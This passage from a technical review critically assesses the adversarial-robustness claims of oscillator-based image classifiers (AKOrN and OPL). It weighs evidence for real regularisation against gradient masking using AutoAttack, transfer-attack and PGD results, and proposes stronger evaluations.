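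The zero scores are conclusive, and they show that AutoAttack can get useful gradients through these layers in at least some cases. The high scores at N = 2 are reliable only if AutoAttack also gets useful gradients there.

### Noisy oscillators

Miyato and colleagues call the oscillators in their N = 2 network noisy because they keep fluctuating from one time step to the next. Networks with N = 2 also struggle to fit their training data in other tasks. On Sudoku puzzles like those seen in training, N = 2 solved 0.3% and N = 4 solved all of them. Miyato and colleagues describe N = 2 as a strong regularity that helps robustness but harms performance on these other tasks, and say that explaining it requires further experiments and mathematics.

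Overshooting may cause the noise, which would fit the projection experiment, since removing the projection removes the overshoot. By itself, it does not explain the difference between N = 2 and N = 4. The oscillator and its pull always lie in one plane, so the arithmetic of the example is the same for any N. If overshooting is responsible, training must lead to stronger pulls or larger steps at N = 2.

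The noise could make a network genuinely robust by leading its later layers to rely on features that small perturbations affect less, as training with noise seems to have done for the VOneBlock.

To compare AKOrN with this kind of regularisation, Miyato and colleagues trained ResNets on images with Gaussian noise. They chose noise levels that lowered the ResNets' clean accuracy to about AKOrN's.

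| Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, noise level 0.2 | 85.2% | 22.3% |
| ResNet, noise level 0.225 | 83.9% | 25.5% |
| AKOrN, N = 2 | 84.6% | 64.9% |

Noise training alone thus achieves a real accuracy under attack of at most 25.5%, which is high for a network that has never trained on attacks. AKOrN scores 39 points higher. This control shows that AKOrN's noise-like handicap and clean accuracy alone don't explain its robustness.

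The comparison with ResNets cannot rule out masked gradients. The ResNets were trained on noisy images but do not fluctuate under attack, whereas AKOrN's oscillators keep fluctuating while the attack computes its gradients. A fairer control would have noise inside its layers during both training and testing, and would be tested with the same attack using expectation over transformation (EoT).

Miyato and colleagues also show that perturbations of up to 64/255 turn images into recognisable pictures of the wrong category. These pictures are weak evidence of robustness, because the defence that Zhang and colleagues broke produced similar ones.

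### Adding predictive pretraining

OPL trains an AKOrN network with N = 2 in two stages. The first, called X-PhiNet, uses no labels. The network receives two altered versions of an image, and a small predictor learns to predict the network's representation of one version from its representation of the other. A second predictor learns to recover a representation of the original image, and a slowly changing copy of the network keeps the targets stable. X-PhiNet's layout is based on the hippocampus and the neocortex, two brain regions involved in memory. In the second stage, the network learns to classify labelled images.

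OPL's designers separated the contributions of oscillators and pretraining. The last column gives accuracy under the "rand" version of AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack "rand", 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with X-PhiNet | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| OPL (AKOrN with X-PhiNet) | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Pretraining does not make an ordinary network more robust to the attack, so the robustness comes from the oscillators. AKOrN alone also came close to the 64.9% in the projection experiment, which replicates that result. On CIFAR-100, OPL reached 50.44%.

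The resemblance to memory systems contributes little. In a preliminary comparison, SimSiam, a simpler method that also predicts one view of an image from another, reached 74.80%, compared with 76.56% for a relative of X-PhiNet. BYOL, another standard method, reached only 46.15%, less than AKOrN without such pretraining.

If the robustness is real, it required little computation. OPL's designers estimate that training took 358 times less computation than for the adversarially trained network that scored 73.71%.

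They also report that OPL beats the diffusion purifier DiffPure, the best earlier randomised defence, by 5.34 points. This lead means little because it relies on a figure of 71.29% for DiffPure, which Lee and Kim had already refuted using better gradients.

### The transfer attack that won

Several other attacks were run on OPL's CIFAR-10 network. PGD used five restarts and averaged five gradients per step. The transfer attack used 100 PGD steps on a ResNet-50 to perturb the images, which were then fed to OPL.

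| Attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.81% | 86.81% |
| Square | 81.81% | – |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% | 82.32% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% | 82.11% |
| AutoAttack "rand" | 76.63% | – |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 70.59% | 78.52% |

The transfer attack did the most damage under both budgets, although it used no information about OPL. This is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Someone with full access to OPL could have used the same perturbations, so the strongest possible white-box attack must do at least as much damage. The white-box attacks in the table fell short of that by about six points. The five OPL networks behind the 76.63% had a standard deviation of only 0.76 points, so the gap isn't due to chance.

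AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial versions, within the budget, of at least 6% of the test images. The 70.59% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image should count as robust only if it survives both attacks, and AutoAttack probably fooled the network on some images where the transfer attack failed. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 10.18 points from the clean 86.81%, and the transfer attack lowered it by 16.22. If they fooled the network on entirely different images, only 60.4% would survive both. The combined figure therefore lies between 60.4% and 70.6%, and publishing the results for each image would make it possible to calculate the exact value.

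The surrogate, an ordinary ResNet-50, was also a poor choice because it has no oscillators and its perturbations were optimised to exploit its own weaknesses. Perturbations from a network more like OPL should transfer better. Zhang and colleagues used a modified copy of the multi-resolution defence to attack it, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%. The 48% is close to OPL's reported accuracy on the same dataset.

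Without the pretraining, AKOrN kept 67.05% accuracy under the transfer attack and 64.98% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack was stronger, as expected, but only by about 2 points. An attack with full access to the model usually has a much larger advantage. Against the retinal network of Vuyyuru and colleagues, for example, PGD lowered accuracy by 37 points more than transferred perturbations did.

The pretraining raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 under the transfer attack. About half of the smaller gain matches the 1.82-point improvement on clean images. Either the pretraining protects mainly against perturbations tailored to the network, or it makes the network's gradients less useful to the attacker. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a better white-box attack.

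### How far the other checks go

To its credit, the OPL paper reports the transfer result and correctly concludes that the AutoAttack figure should not be treated as the worst case. It notes that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure further, but its abstract still leads with 76.63%.

They present three more results as signs that the gradients are informative. First, the attack averaged gradients over random starting directions, a step missing from many papers on noisy networks. Twenty runs may still be too few, as they were for the multi-resolution defence.

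Second, accuracy under PGD fell steadily as the number of steps grew, which would not happen if the gradients contained no information. But the decline was levelling off, with a drop of only 0.41 points between 50 and 100 steps. More steps of the same kind are unlikely to close the remaining 5.5-point gap to the transfer attack. This gap suggests that PGD was getting stuck or heading in poor directions.

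Third, Square did less damage than the gradient attacks. When gradients are badly masked, Square often does more damage, as in the tests of networks whose units compete. This check is weaker against a random network, because the scores vary from run to run and Square will sometimes keep a useless change and discard a good one.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show that such checks can fail badly. They placed a small convolutional denoiser in front of a frozen classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial images, for at most one pass through the data, with a tiny learning rate. Every operation in the combined network has a gradient, and a shortcut connection helps the gradient flow, but 50-step PGD with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. A variant of BPDA fooled the network on nearly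 every image.

The Square attack was partly effective against single networks of this kind but failed when Boytsov and colleagues combined three of them and picked one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble. The published version, Boytsov (2025), gives the maximum perturbation as 8/255, the same as for OPL.

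Given this precedent, neither smooth operations nor a weak result for Square is enough to show that the oscillator networks have usable gradients. The precedent does not prove that these networks mask their gradients too. The denoisers were trained against PGD and could have learned to mislead it, but AKOrN and OPL were not trained on any attacks, so their training did not directly reward masking.

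### A narrow range of settings

The OPL paper also reports many runs with other settings, including unfavourable ones. All of these runs used the same evaluation protocol as the main result. The table shows a selection.

| Run | Clean | AutoAttack "rand" |
|---|---|---|
| N = 2, main result | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| N = 2, no randomness | 85.25% | 76.81% |
| N = 2, five steps per layer | 65.36% | 54.05% |
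| N = 2, changed loss weight, first run | 87.91% | 75.85% |
| N = 2, changed loss weight, second run | 89.61% | 30.13% |
| N = 4 | 92.06% | 0.03% |
| N = 4, shorter training on labels | 81.65% | 4.01% |

Every network with N = 4 had close to zero accuracy under attack. The best reached 4.01%, and its clean accuracy was lower than OPL's, so giving up clean accuracy does not by itself make a network robust.

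The designers suggest that oscillators with a single angle have to move together, which prevents individual features from following the attacker's gradient. With N = 4, a perturbation could change the oscillators in directions that this agreement does not control. This is plausible because there are more free angles at N = 4. OPL has 128 numbers at each image position, which form 64 oscillators with one angle each at N = 2, or 32 with three each at N = 4, for a total of 96 angles. But a 50% increase in angles seems small for a drop from 76.63% to 0.03%. The designers present the idea as a conjecture and have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

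The run with 30.13% is puzzling because its listed settings all match those of the run with 75.85%. Either the two runs differed in something unlisted, or training can end in two very different states. The less robust network was more accurate on clean images, as in the N = 4 and projection experiments.

The main result has a smaller discrepancy. A run listed with the exact settings of the published training command scored 74.20%, more than three standard deviations below the average of 76.63%. The list also gives the clean accuracy of 86.81% for a run with 700 rounds of pretraining instead of 400, and the description of the experiments gives both numbers of rounds for the main network. None of this affects the conclusion about transfer, but anyone who repeats the attack should first establish which network produced which figure.

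### The variant without randomness

The most informative run is the network without random starting directions. It gives the same gradient every time and still scores 76.81%, so random gradients cannot fully explain the result. This is some evidence of real robustness, and it distinguishes OPL from the adversarially trained networks with added noise that Popovic and colleagues examined, which lost their advantage once the attack averaged the noise away.

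However, the attack on this variant was weaker than the name AutoAttack implies. The stated protocol used the "rand" version, which averages 20 gradients at a time. For a network without randomness, those 20 gradients are identical, so the test amounts to two plain APGD attacks. The standard version is the proper test for such a network.

Overshooting oscillators would be hardest to detect without random starting directions. Random directions let EoT average over many slightly different paths, which smooths out some of the ripples in the loss. Without this averaging, each APGD step follows whichever ripple the image is on.

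### Regularisation, masking or both

Several findings suggest that the robustness comes from real regularisation rather than hidden gradients. The robust networks fit clean images less well, as adversarially trained networks do. They also remain robust under EoT, under 100 PGD steps and when randomness is removed. Most importantly, OPL keeps 70.59% accuracy against perturbations computed on an ordinary network, and hidden gradients cannot explain this because the attack never used OPL's gradients. Such transfer attacks are weak, though, and an ordinary network with a different architecture can also withstand many of them.

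Other findings point to gradient masking: the white-box attacks were less effective than that weak attack under both budgets, PGD levelled off too early, and the robustness depends on the setting in which the oscillators fluctuate. Both explanations are probably partly right, because noise-like fluctuations would regularise the network during training and disturb the attacker's gradients afterwards. The results for noise-trained ResNets suggest that regularisation of this kind gives about 25% at 8/255, although the oscillators may regularise more effectively.

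An attack on the variant without randomness could separate the two effects. The attacker could use BPDA, leaving out the projection when computing gradients. In the worked example, the version without the projection settles smoothly towards the same target, so its gradient should be a better guide to the effect of a larger change. The attacker could also average gradients over slightly shifted copies of the image, which smooths ripples that EoT can't smooth, or compute perturbations on separately trained oscillator networks, including those with N = 4.

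Zhang and colleagues' two direct checks, plotting the loss and retraining the last layer, would also help. A plot would show whether the loss has ripples at N = 2 that are missing at N = 4. All of these tests are feasible. Miyato and colleagues found that AKOrN took 13.58 milliseconds to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8.84 for the repeated convolution, and OPL's designers have released their code.
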